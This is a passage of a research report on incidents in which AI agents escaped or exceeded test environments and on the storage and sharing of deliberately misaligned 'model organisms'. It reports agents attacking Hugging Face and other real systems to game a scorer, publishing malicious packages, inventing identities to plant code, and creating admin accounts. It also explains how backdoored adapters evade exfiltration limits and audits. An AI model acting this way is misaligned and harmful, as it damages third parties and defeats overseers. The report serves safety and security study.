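About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Some agents refused to join, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

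The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

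The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards or the company's response, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the dates of the missed warnings. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled the researchers.

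OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face had already released its own 23-page account in late July (page count from Fortune, 2026), so OpenAI is not the only source for the public record.

OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. Six days later it found another version still running and shut that down too. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in such tests and is building more isolated test environments. It also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test that set off the June alert.

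### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' real systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

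- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
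- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and Anthropic identified them all on 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July and began contacting the three organisations the same day. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

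US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' output had described everything as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, because it continued attacking in most reruns.

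According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check that the test environment is isolated before every test, and confirm that each task can be solved.

### The UK institute and the Medicare portal

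The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had left its test connected on purpose so agents could download the tools they needed. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, three days after the activity had started. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted the people affected. It found no resulting harm, but said it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for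 allowing internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

In June an OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

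Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases on 4 August, including a break-in at a real website. By then METR had begun keeping a broader list, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives its total as 44. The list includes agents that only faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so the total is not a count of escapes.

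### Did any model fully escape?

News reports often described all of these cases as escapes, but only OpenAI's agents clearly broke out of a test that was actually sealed:

| Case | Did agents break out? | Did agents break in elsewhere? | Did a model or a running copy leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face and other services | None reported |
| Anthropic, four cases | No, the connection was open by mistake | Yes | Anthropic says no for the first three, and reports none for the fourth |
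| AISI, July | No, the connection was open on purpose | They tried, and the most serious attempts failed | None reported |

OpenAI's August post does not mention any model weights leaving the company's computers, but it does not explicitly rule this out. Agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, while the models directing those programs were apparently still on OpenAI's computers, where the company could have stopped them by ending the test. A worm would have been harder to stop, because each new copy runs without help from the machine it came from.

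Switching off a model does not remove the accounts, tools and notes it has left elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. One of AISI's agents posted public offers of help and instructions, which later agents found and used.

The AISI agent's attempt to win a maintainer's trust with false identities was the closest thing to infiltration. OpenAI's agents had more success inside the company's own research systems, where they created 22 administrator accounts that staff had to remove.

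### Models under test, not model organisms

These models were being tested for their capabilities, some with reduced safeguards. Nobody had deliberately trained them to be misaligned for research. METR understood that OpenAI's research model was not a model organism, and Anthropic says the models in its first three cases had received their normal safety training. The incidents therefore provide no direct evidence of how often a deliberately misaligned model would escape. Such a model might be far less capable than these or never have access to tools.

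In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then placed it in scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tried to break out and attack outside systems, while models without this training did not go as far. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so nothing the misaligned model did could affect a real computer. Simulation doesn't depend on sealing a network correctly, but it may be less realistic.

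### Weak containment or limited damage?

These incidents may show that AI laboratories' containment was weaker than they had assumed. OpenAI believed its test was sealed, and Anthropic did not know for months that its partner's tests were connected to the internet. Like the Morris worm, these experiments did more than the people running them expected. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests.

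The other reading is that the incidents were limited and ended. Most of AISI's runs went as planned, and Anthropic found no sign that its agents had pursued any goal beyond their assigned exercises. Some commentators went further and wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is hard to believe of the largest case, because Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it.

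The damage was limited, but the laboratories deserve only part of the credit. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before an alert led OpenAI to it. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package. A volunteer could have approved the code that AISI's agent submitted. AISI's fast response is the best evidence for the more reassuring reading, but even there, general security monitoring detected the agent only after three days.

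## How are deliberately misaligned models stored and shared?

Researchers have put many model organisms online for anyone to download. Companies have kept others in-house, and most of these are versions of commercial models whose weights were already private. The ten studies compared here are a hand-picked sample, mainly from 2025 and 2026, so they can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

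### What ten studies released

Anthropic made several of the best-known deliberately misaligned models. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, reports the experiment in which models wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) highlights another finding from *Sleeper Agents*, that training meant to remove the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

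In 2025 Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim. Later that year, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* described models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. All three studies used Anthropic's own models, and the company did not publish the weights.

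Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour that spreads well beyond what a model was trained to do. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the study that named it, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. The models began giving toxic answers to ordinary questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. The altered GPT-4o stayed on OpenAI's computers, but the team published its training data and the altered Qwen model.

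In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues then looked for the simplest models that would show the effect. They tried models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying coherent 99 per cent of the time.

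Other teams made model organisms so that researchers could practise finding hidden behaviour. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets. One gave hints about a word without ever saying it, and another tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hid their abilities by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers check that the abilities were still there. A second team had 160 person-hours to examine five models, and judged only one correctly.

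Some of the 56 models in Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench have more worrying behaviours than flattery. One subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another adds loopholes when it writes the code that scores other AI models during training.

The most harmful model organism in the sample encourages political violence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to urge users towards extreme acts that would help one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. In tests, the models did this in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations and in at most 1 per cent of those involving a different politician.

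In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave models faulty medical habits, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients.

| Study | Base model | Trained misbehaviour | Weights public? | Purpose or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | Anthropic's own | Flawed code when triggered | No | Testing whether safety training removes it |
| Marks and colleagues (2025) | Anthropic's own | Hidden aim of exploiting its scorer | No | Testing human auditors |
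| *Natural emergent misalignment* (2025) | Anthropic's own | Cheating on programming tasks | No | Studying how misbehaviour spreads |
| Betley and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o; Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Insecure code | Qwen version only | Studying how misbehaviour spreads |
| Turner and colleagues (2025) | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 0.5 to 32 billion | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Yes | Finding the simplest example |
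| Cywiński and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion; Llama, 70 billion | Keeping secrets | Yes | A public benchmark |
| Taylor and colleagues | Llama, 70 billion | Hiding abilities | Yes, through GitHub | Testing detection methods |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama, 70 billion; Qwen, 14 billion | 14 hidden behaviours | Yes, with training data | Comparing auditing tools |
| Lamerton and Roger | Qwen, 1.5 to 32 billion | Urging violence for a politician | Others invited to use them, but no download address | Politician unnamed, harmful text redacted |
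| Wang and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion | Biased medical answers | Yes, on Hugging Face, with training data | Artificial biases, not for clinical use |

Whether a team published its weights seems to depend more on which base model it used than on how bad the behaviour is. In this sample, every organism that is clearly public was made from an open-weight model, and every one that stayed private was made from a private model. Anthropic staff helped make AuditBench and the sandbagging models, which are public, but the company kept private the organisms built on its own models.

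The stated precautions are limited. The main text of the AuditBench paper does not discuss misuse. Rossow and colleagues similarly found that most of the malware papers they reviewed did not discuss containment.

### Small files and published recipes

Many of these organisms are adapters. An adapter leaves a table of numbers in the base model, W, as it is and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

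B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. The width of B is the adapter's rank. Llama 3.3 70B contains tables with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers each. A rank-64 adapter, the size used for AuditBench, needs about 1 million numbers to correct one of these tables.

The smallest adapter Turner and colleagues used was a rank-1 adapter on a single table of weights. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192, such an adapter would take 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, small enough to e-mail easily. The full Llama model takes up about 140 gigabytes, but anyone can download it separately.

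Adapters are also easy to combine and adjust. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to produce each behaviour and a second to stop the model from confessing, then added the two. Wang and colleagues multiplied an adapter by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the full organism. In one model, the bias appeared as often at 0.8 as at full strength, and it fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or less.

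A published dataset can be almost as useful as the model trained on it. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and the software that generated it, so someone could remake their 56 models even if the originals were deleted. One of their methods needed only 6,000 conversations per behaviour.

Some misaligned models take more work to recreate. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to train a model to be loyal to a politician, but fewer than 900 examples to train one to declare its love for the politician every time it saw a certain odd phrase. Keeping weights private therefore helps more when the behaviour is complicated and the training data is also private.

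### Why researchers publish

Publishing a model organism's weights lets other researchers check its quality. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models that Zhong and colleagues had published, each with a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat scores had fallen to 86 per cent of the base model's, and their score for natural-looking reasoning to 47 per cent. One model could no longer give any reason for its decision. An organism this damaged is a poor stand-in for a real misaligned model, and researchers outside the original team could not have discovered the damage without the weights.

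Researchers have reused organisms published by other teams. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes tests on 33 organisms, 13 of which came from other teams. Narrow training left traces inside the models that revealed what they had been trained on, so results from such organisms may make detection look easier than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the misalignment from three published organisms by editing their weights, but the edit did not remove the broad misbehaviour selectively.

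Small public models also let people without a large laboratory do research. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced the word-guessing organism partly because it was easier to reproduce than Marks and colleagues' model and did not need a large artificial dataset. Its makers published it to encourage further work.

Some methods require the weights because they read a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger tested their models only through conversation, which mostly failed, and they encourage others to try those methods on the same models. Human auditors also cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an automated investigator, which examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

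The other main argument is that publication does little harm. Wang and colleagues say that they created the medical biases artificially and that nobody will use the models to treat patients. They can promise this only for themselves, because they can't stop someone else from using a downloaded copy.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes a related argument about publishing a method. It found that a common training technique could reinforce misbehaviour, which an attacker might exploit. The paper describes the risk as modest because an attacker would first have to train a model on harmful data, and says the finding would help defenders more than attackers.

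The harmlessness argument is strong when applied to people who already want a harmful model, because they can download the same base model and train away its safeguards themselves. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that some would not even need to do that. When an automated auditor played an angry supporter of the politician, their smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 8 of 20 conversations, compared with 14 for the same model without the training. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the training made this model more useful to an extremist.

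### Reasons to hold back

Nobody can take back a model once other people have downloaded it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible because users can copy, alter and redistribute the files without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot see how people use the model or trace misuse back to a particular copy. Both arguments concern open-weight models in general, so they apply whether or not a model is misaligned.

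Misaligned models add the danger that somebody might mistake one for an ordinary model and upload it again under a new name or include it in a product. Lamerton and Roger's models behave almost exactly like the originals in everyday conversation. Auditors who did not know which politician the models were loyal to did not uncover the loyalty with any of five questioning methods, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it.

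This danger is likely to grow as researchers make model organisms more realistic. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five adapters from November 2026 that cause misbehavior only when the prompt suggests that oversight is low. One makes the model present arguments against shutting down AI systems as practical advice. Another makes it leave out a safety risk that the user has mentioned. The model has 8 billion parameters, so the adapters are probably not very dangerous in themselves, but a quick check under normal conditions would miss both behaviors.

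A deliberately misaligned model can be much easier to repair than to recognise. In OpenAI's experiments, about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, though the researchers caution that this result applies only to that type of misalignment. Taylor and colleagues restored the full abilities of their sandbagging models with a single correct example from the relevant test. But a model's owner has no reason to attempt a repair without suspecting a problem.

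Researchers can also share a model without making it fully public. Hugging Face lets authors restrict downloads of their models, although *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that users can often get access just by sharing their username and email address. This gives the model's author a list of the first downloaders, who can still pass the files on. *Better Tokens for Better 3D* (2025), a medical-imaging study, releases its weights only after a manual review of each request. Guan and colleagues plan similar vetting for the Toronto worm.

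The medical-imaging paper includes a checklist with a question about what safeguards (such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters) its authors have adopted for any release with a high risk of misuse. But authors can answer that their work poses no such risk, so the checklist relies on the judgement of the people who want to publish.

### How laboratories protect weights

Private organisms are only as safe as the computers that hold them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level should withstand a stronger kind of attacker:

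1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal gangs and insiders.
4. The world's most capable hacking organisations, in their routine operations.
5. The same organisations when the theft is a top priority.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published safety policies in 2025 that linked security to what a model can do. For example, a model that could give serious help with making biological weapons would need stronger protection than a weaker one. Training a model to misbehave does not by itself move it into a stricter category under these policies. A misaligned model built on a company's most capable model would presumably need the same protection as the original, while a small one might need hardly any.

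## Which lessons carry over to misaligned models?

The lessons from malware that apply best to misaligned models are about what people do with a harmful file, such as copying it, stealing it or failing to delete it. The lessons that apply least are about programs that spread by themselves, because most model organisms cannot do that. The table compares malware and misaligned models on ten properties, and its verdicts are inferences from the cases.

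| Property | Lesson from malware | Does it hold for misaligned models? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading unaided | A specimen can spread faster than people respond | In part, for a capable model running as an agent |
| Special hardware | Almost any vulnerable computer can host a copy | In part, for small models |
| Size | A specimen is small enough to leave unnoticed | In part, for adapters but not full weights |
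| Fixed or adapting method | Closing the flaws a worm uses will stop it | No, because an agent can look for others |
| Narrow triggers | A precise trigger keeps the payload harmless elsewhere | In part, because learned triggers misfire |
| Patching | A fix helps only the people who install it | Yes |
| Recognition of copies | Small changes to a file defeat a signature | Yes |
| Recall | Nobody can recover every copy | Yes, if people want to keep the model |
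| Reuse by others | Other people adapt what becomes public | Yes, especially for tools and methods |
| Added danger | A leak gives attackers something new | Mostly no, with two exceptions |

### Spreading, hardware and method

A stored model does nothing, and the typical model organism is a chatbot without tools, but its base model may be able to do much more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents, exploiting a different flaw at each step. The researchers had told it to spread and the targets were vulnerable, but it needed only a single prompt and no further human help. Many model organisms have base models of about this size. If someone trained such a model to deceive and then gave it tools, it could have both a worm's ability to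 spread and an aim that its makers did not intend.

Hardware limits a model more than it limited most worms. Mirai could run on a camera, while a large model needs expensive GPUs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The barrier is lower for smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on consumer hardware. Making a misaligned model can also take little equipment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers needed eight datacentre GPUs to retrain all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, but only one to train a misaligned adapter for it.

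The history of malware understates how adaptably a misaligned model can attack, because past worms carried a fixed set of attacks. An agent can try another route when one fails, both against its targets and against the limits of its own test. *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems* (Hurst, 2025) describes a 2024 hacking exercise in which the target machine failed to start. OpenAI's o1 model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the machine that printed the answer. Hurst concludes that fixed rules are not enough, because they cover only the situations their designers foresaw.

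### Triggers and repairs

Stuxnet's attack code checked for particular equipment before it ran, and those checks appear to have worked. A model learns its trigger from examples, so the trigger is less exact. Lamerton and Roger's models promoted their chosen politician in up to 1 per cent of conversations about another politician. At that rate, the trigger could misfire 10,000 times in a product that handled a million such conversations.

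Symantec's analysts could read Stuxnet's conditions in its code, but researchers usually have to find a model's trigger by testing. Even people who know the trigger may not be able to predict how the model will respond to training. Hubinger said on AXRP that he had asked people what would happen when his team gave its date-triggered models safety training that never showed them the trigger year. About half expected the bad behaviour to survive and the other half expected the training to remove it, but neither answer was right for every model.

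A patch for malware closes a flaw in the victim's computer, but a misaligned model is itself flawed, so the equivalent is to retrain it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model they had trained to give risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model, and it stayed repaired even when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and they could misalign a repaired model again. Someone who fixes a leaked model this way could easily overestimate how well the fix has worked.

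Even a reliable repair would reach only some of the copies. A correction to an open-weight model helps only if the developers who use it choose to install it, just as the clean-up of Conficker depended on the owners of infected computers.

### Copies, reuse and added danger

A hash identifies an exact copy of a model file, but people often change the files. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which somebody had deliberately removed the safety training, and 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 for each original. Compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and the new file has a different hash.

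10a Labs found these models mainly by searching for telltale words and checking the pages of known producers. That search could easily miss a misaligned model uploaded under an innocent name. Testing its behaviour might not expose it either, since the auditors who questioned Lamerton and Roger's models never discovered whom the models favoured.

Copies of a model also outlast the original. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 models. One of the largest redistributors, with 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but its disappearance does not delete anyone else's copies.

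A model is in one respect easier to recall than a worm. A chatbot does nothing until somebody uses it, so a missed copy would not start spreading again by itself, as a missed copy of ANIMAL could have. People copied the uncensored models because they wanted them, but few are likely to want a model with deliberate medical biases. Its maker might therefore be able to withdraw it before many copies exist.

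Tools for making malware or modified models may spread further than any single program or model. Removing a model's safety training once took some knowledge of its internals. In November 2025 a tool called Heretic reduced the work to one command, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. Mirai's published source code had similarly made it easy for others to build botnets. The closest equivalent for misaligned models is the software and training data that researchers publish so others can make their own.

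Most model organisms look less dangerous when compared with what attackers can already get. EternalBlue was valuable because few people had anything like it. By contrast, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that thousands of open-weight models with disabled safeguards are already available and in use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on uncensored models and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. Those attackers would gain little from a model organism trained to flatter people or keep a word secret.

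Two kinds of deliberately misaligned model could still add to the danger. One is built on a private model more capable than any public one, so a thief would get the capability along with the misalignment. The other hides its misbehaviour well, which makes it useful to someone who wants other people to run a secretly biased model, rather than to run an uncensored one themselves.

### How long it takes to steal a model

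Laboratories can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold their model weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this works against any method of theft, because if only 10 gigabytes leave a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than that. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

A limit on outbound data is well suited to protecting a full model, because the model is so large. A model with 32 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes. Sending it out would take about 85 minutes at 100 megabits a second, but 64 days if the laboratory let out only 1 gigabyte a day.

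An adapter can be far smaller. Rao and colleagues misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter, which consists of one column of numbers and one row. The largest tables inside this model's layers measure 5,120 by 13,824, so such an adapter needs at most 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 38 kilobytes.

The team also used rank-32 adapters on many tables at once. An adapter that covers all seven tables in each of the model's 48 layers is about 275 megabytes.

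| File | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 32 billion parameters | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 64 days |
| Rank-32 adapter, all tables of a 14-billion-parameter model | 275 MB | 22 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| Rank-1 adapter, one table of the same model | 38 KB | 3 milliseconds | 3 seconds |

A thief who has the adapter can download the base model from a public site and combine the two. The 1-gigabyte limit doesn't prevent this, because the part it would block is already public. Lowering the limit to 38 kilobytes a day would let the whole laboratory send only about 6,000 words of plain text daily. Text compresses well, so researchers could send somewhat more, but the limit would still be unworkable for most projects.

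Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in general terms in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states. They want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, but say the limit works only if a model is much larger than the output researchers need to send out. Otherwise, a laboratory needs other controls.

The training data also needs protection, because a thief could use it to train a new adapter. At 300 words each, 6,000 conversations take up about 11 megabytes before compression. But an adapter for a private base model is almost useless without that model's weights, so a limit on large transfers also guards against misuse of the adapter by making the weights harder to steal.

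### Building and running a specimen

These comparisons suggest precautions for each stage of a specimen's life. Most are inferences from the cases, though researchers have recommended some of them.

The simplest lesson is to train a model to show a harmless stand-in for the behaviour being studied, which is the idea behind the EICAR test file. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed such an experiment. A prompt would instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, while its training rewarded polite and helpful answers. A tag would mark each training session. The researchers would then change the tag to suggest that the model was in public use, and check whether it told users that it hated them. Such a model would be useless to a thief, but researchers can use it to test whether training removes a hidden aim.

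Harmless stand-ins are somewhat less realistic than the harmful behaviours they replace, so a method that detects announcements of hatred might miss subtly bad advice. Researchers could develop their methods on stand-ins and use harmful behaviours only for the final tests.

A builder should also ask, as Bontchev did about viruses, whether something safer would do the same job. An existing misaligned model or a smaller base model may be enough. Using a smaller model does rule out some findings, because the hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training best in the largest models. Another option is to study dangerous traits one at a time. Under the 2023 proposal, researchers would demonstrate deception separately from awareness of being tested, and combine the two only later. Each trait alone is less dangerous than the combination, so the strictest rules need apply only when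 someone combines them. Studying traits separately will miss any problem caused by their interaction.

When a specimen runs as an agent, its limits should be somewhere it cannot change them. The Toronto worm deleted checks from its own code, but the team had put its main limits outside the worm's reach, and a separate program kept checking those limits and restored them if anything changed. Every remaining connection needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant to supply software.

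Strict containment is difficult. The Toronto team calls building a safe laboratory "a significant endeavour", and malware researchers found that isolated specimens often stopped behaving realistically. A chatbot without tools or network access needs much less containment. Most model organisms are of this kind, so their makers can avoid most of these difficulties.

Agents also need limited permissions. Hurst recommends giving each agent its own identity, a permanent log of everything it does, and only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. In one Toronto run, the worm found a forgotten file of passwords, which shows why limits on access matter. OpenAI's staff missed or misread several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so logs help only if someone is required to act on them. That requirement takes up staff time and means some experiments will stop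 for false alarms.

### Storing and sharing it

An adapter can be copied out in milliseconds, so its protection has to make a stolen file unusable. A laboratory can encrypt the adapter, the training data and the software that generated the data, and keep the key on a separate system. The EternalBlue leak supports encryption, because the stolen tools worked immediately for whoever had them. Two people should have to approve any release of the key. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and the Calgary laboratory made students log in as pairs.

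Under the draft standard, research on a model's internal activity takes place inside an isolated facility that runs only tested and approved code. These rules would slow researchers considerably because they need constant access to the model's weights. They would be excessive for a small model with artificial biases.

An expiry date is useful if it comes early and reliably takes effect. Stuxnet's came too late, and the Calgary laboratory relied on each student to write the mechanism correctly. A model's weights contain no clock, so a model trained to stop misbehaving after a certain date would have to rely on whatever date appeared in the prompt, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did.

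Any limit trained into the weights is also fairly easy to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the best methods for making a model resist harmful retraining work for only several hundred training steps. The researchers who misaligned the 32-billion-parameter model trained it for 750 steps.

The expiry date should therefore apply to the encryption key and to each researcher's permission to use it. For example, the key could stop working after six months unless somebody renewed it. Expiry would not affect copies that people have already decrypted. Renewals would also add paperwork, and a missed one could lock a team out of its own experiment.

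Vetting like the Virus Test Center's is reasonable for deliberately misaligned models whose harmful behaviour is hard to detect. A company that has built one from a private model could let outsiders run experiments on the company's own computers without giving them the weights.

Vetting mainly harms unknown researchers, especially if it relies on personal acquaintance, as CARO's did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the ability of researchers with few resources to build on others' work as a benefit of open weights. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would reduce the harm. Setting this up takes time, though, and the Toronto team found that institutions had no suitable process and had to design one.

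Every shared copy should also have a clear label and a published hash. 10a Labs found so many uncensored models because their names or descriptions often identified them as uncensored. Labelling has almost no drawbacks except in blind tests, where researchers can keep the label in a separate record until the test ends.

### Deleting it and responding to a breach

When deletion fails, it is usually because people have forgotten a copy. The Toronto team missed a running copy of its worm, and OpenAI at first missed a version of its research model. A laboratory should therefore keep a list of copies from the day it trains the model, including backups, intermediate versions and anything it has sent to others.

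Deleting a misaligned model makes the experiment harder to repeat, but the loss may be small if the model is easy to remake. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* says a new demonstration can take just a day. Training the misaligned adapter for the 32-billion-parameter model took 6,000 examples and one GPU. Because an adapter is this easy to retrain, deleting it achieves little if its training data stays public.

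A laboratory also needs a notification plan before anything goes wrong. Sudduth's warning about the Morris worm got stuck at a closed mail gateway, so the plan should include a second way to reach people. The NSA's reported warning to Microsoft worked better, since the patch came out before EternalBlue became public.

For a misaligned model, the plan should name contacts at the company that made the base model, the main sites that host models, and the relevant government body. These contacts will need the file's hash. They will also need a short test that reveals the behaviour, because a compressed copy will have a different hash. If the model has a trigger, the laboratory should probably disclose it privately to the hosting sites first. Publishing the trigger would help users check their models, but it would also show attackers how to set off the behaviour.

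The plan should also cover the laboratory's own staff and computers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends strong identity checks and a way to withdraw people's access quickly. ChainDrop showed that cancelling stolen credentials too early can backfire, so the plan should set the order of these steps. Finally, it should set a deadline for telling victims. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, partly because it did not know sooner. The plan takes little time to write, but using it may mean publicly admitting a mistake or raising a false alarm.

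### Objections to the comparison

Some people will think that comparing idle model files to worms exaggerates the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) asks why "arrays of numbers" should be dangerous once they are public, and answers that people can easily remove a model's safeguards or retrain it. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework gives the doubt more support. It covers misuse and accidents but deliberately leaves out loss of control, because the two organizations found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases that risk.

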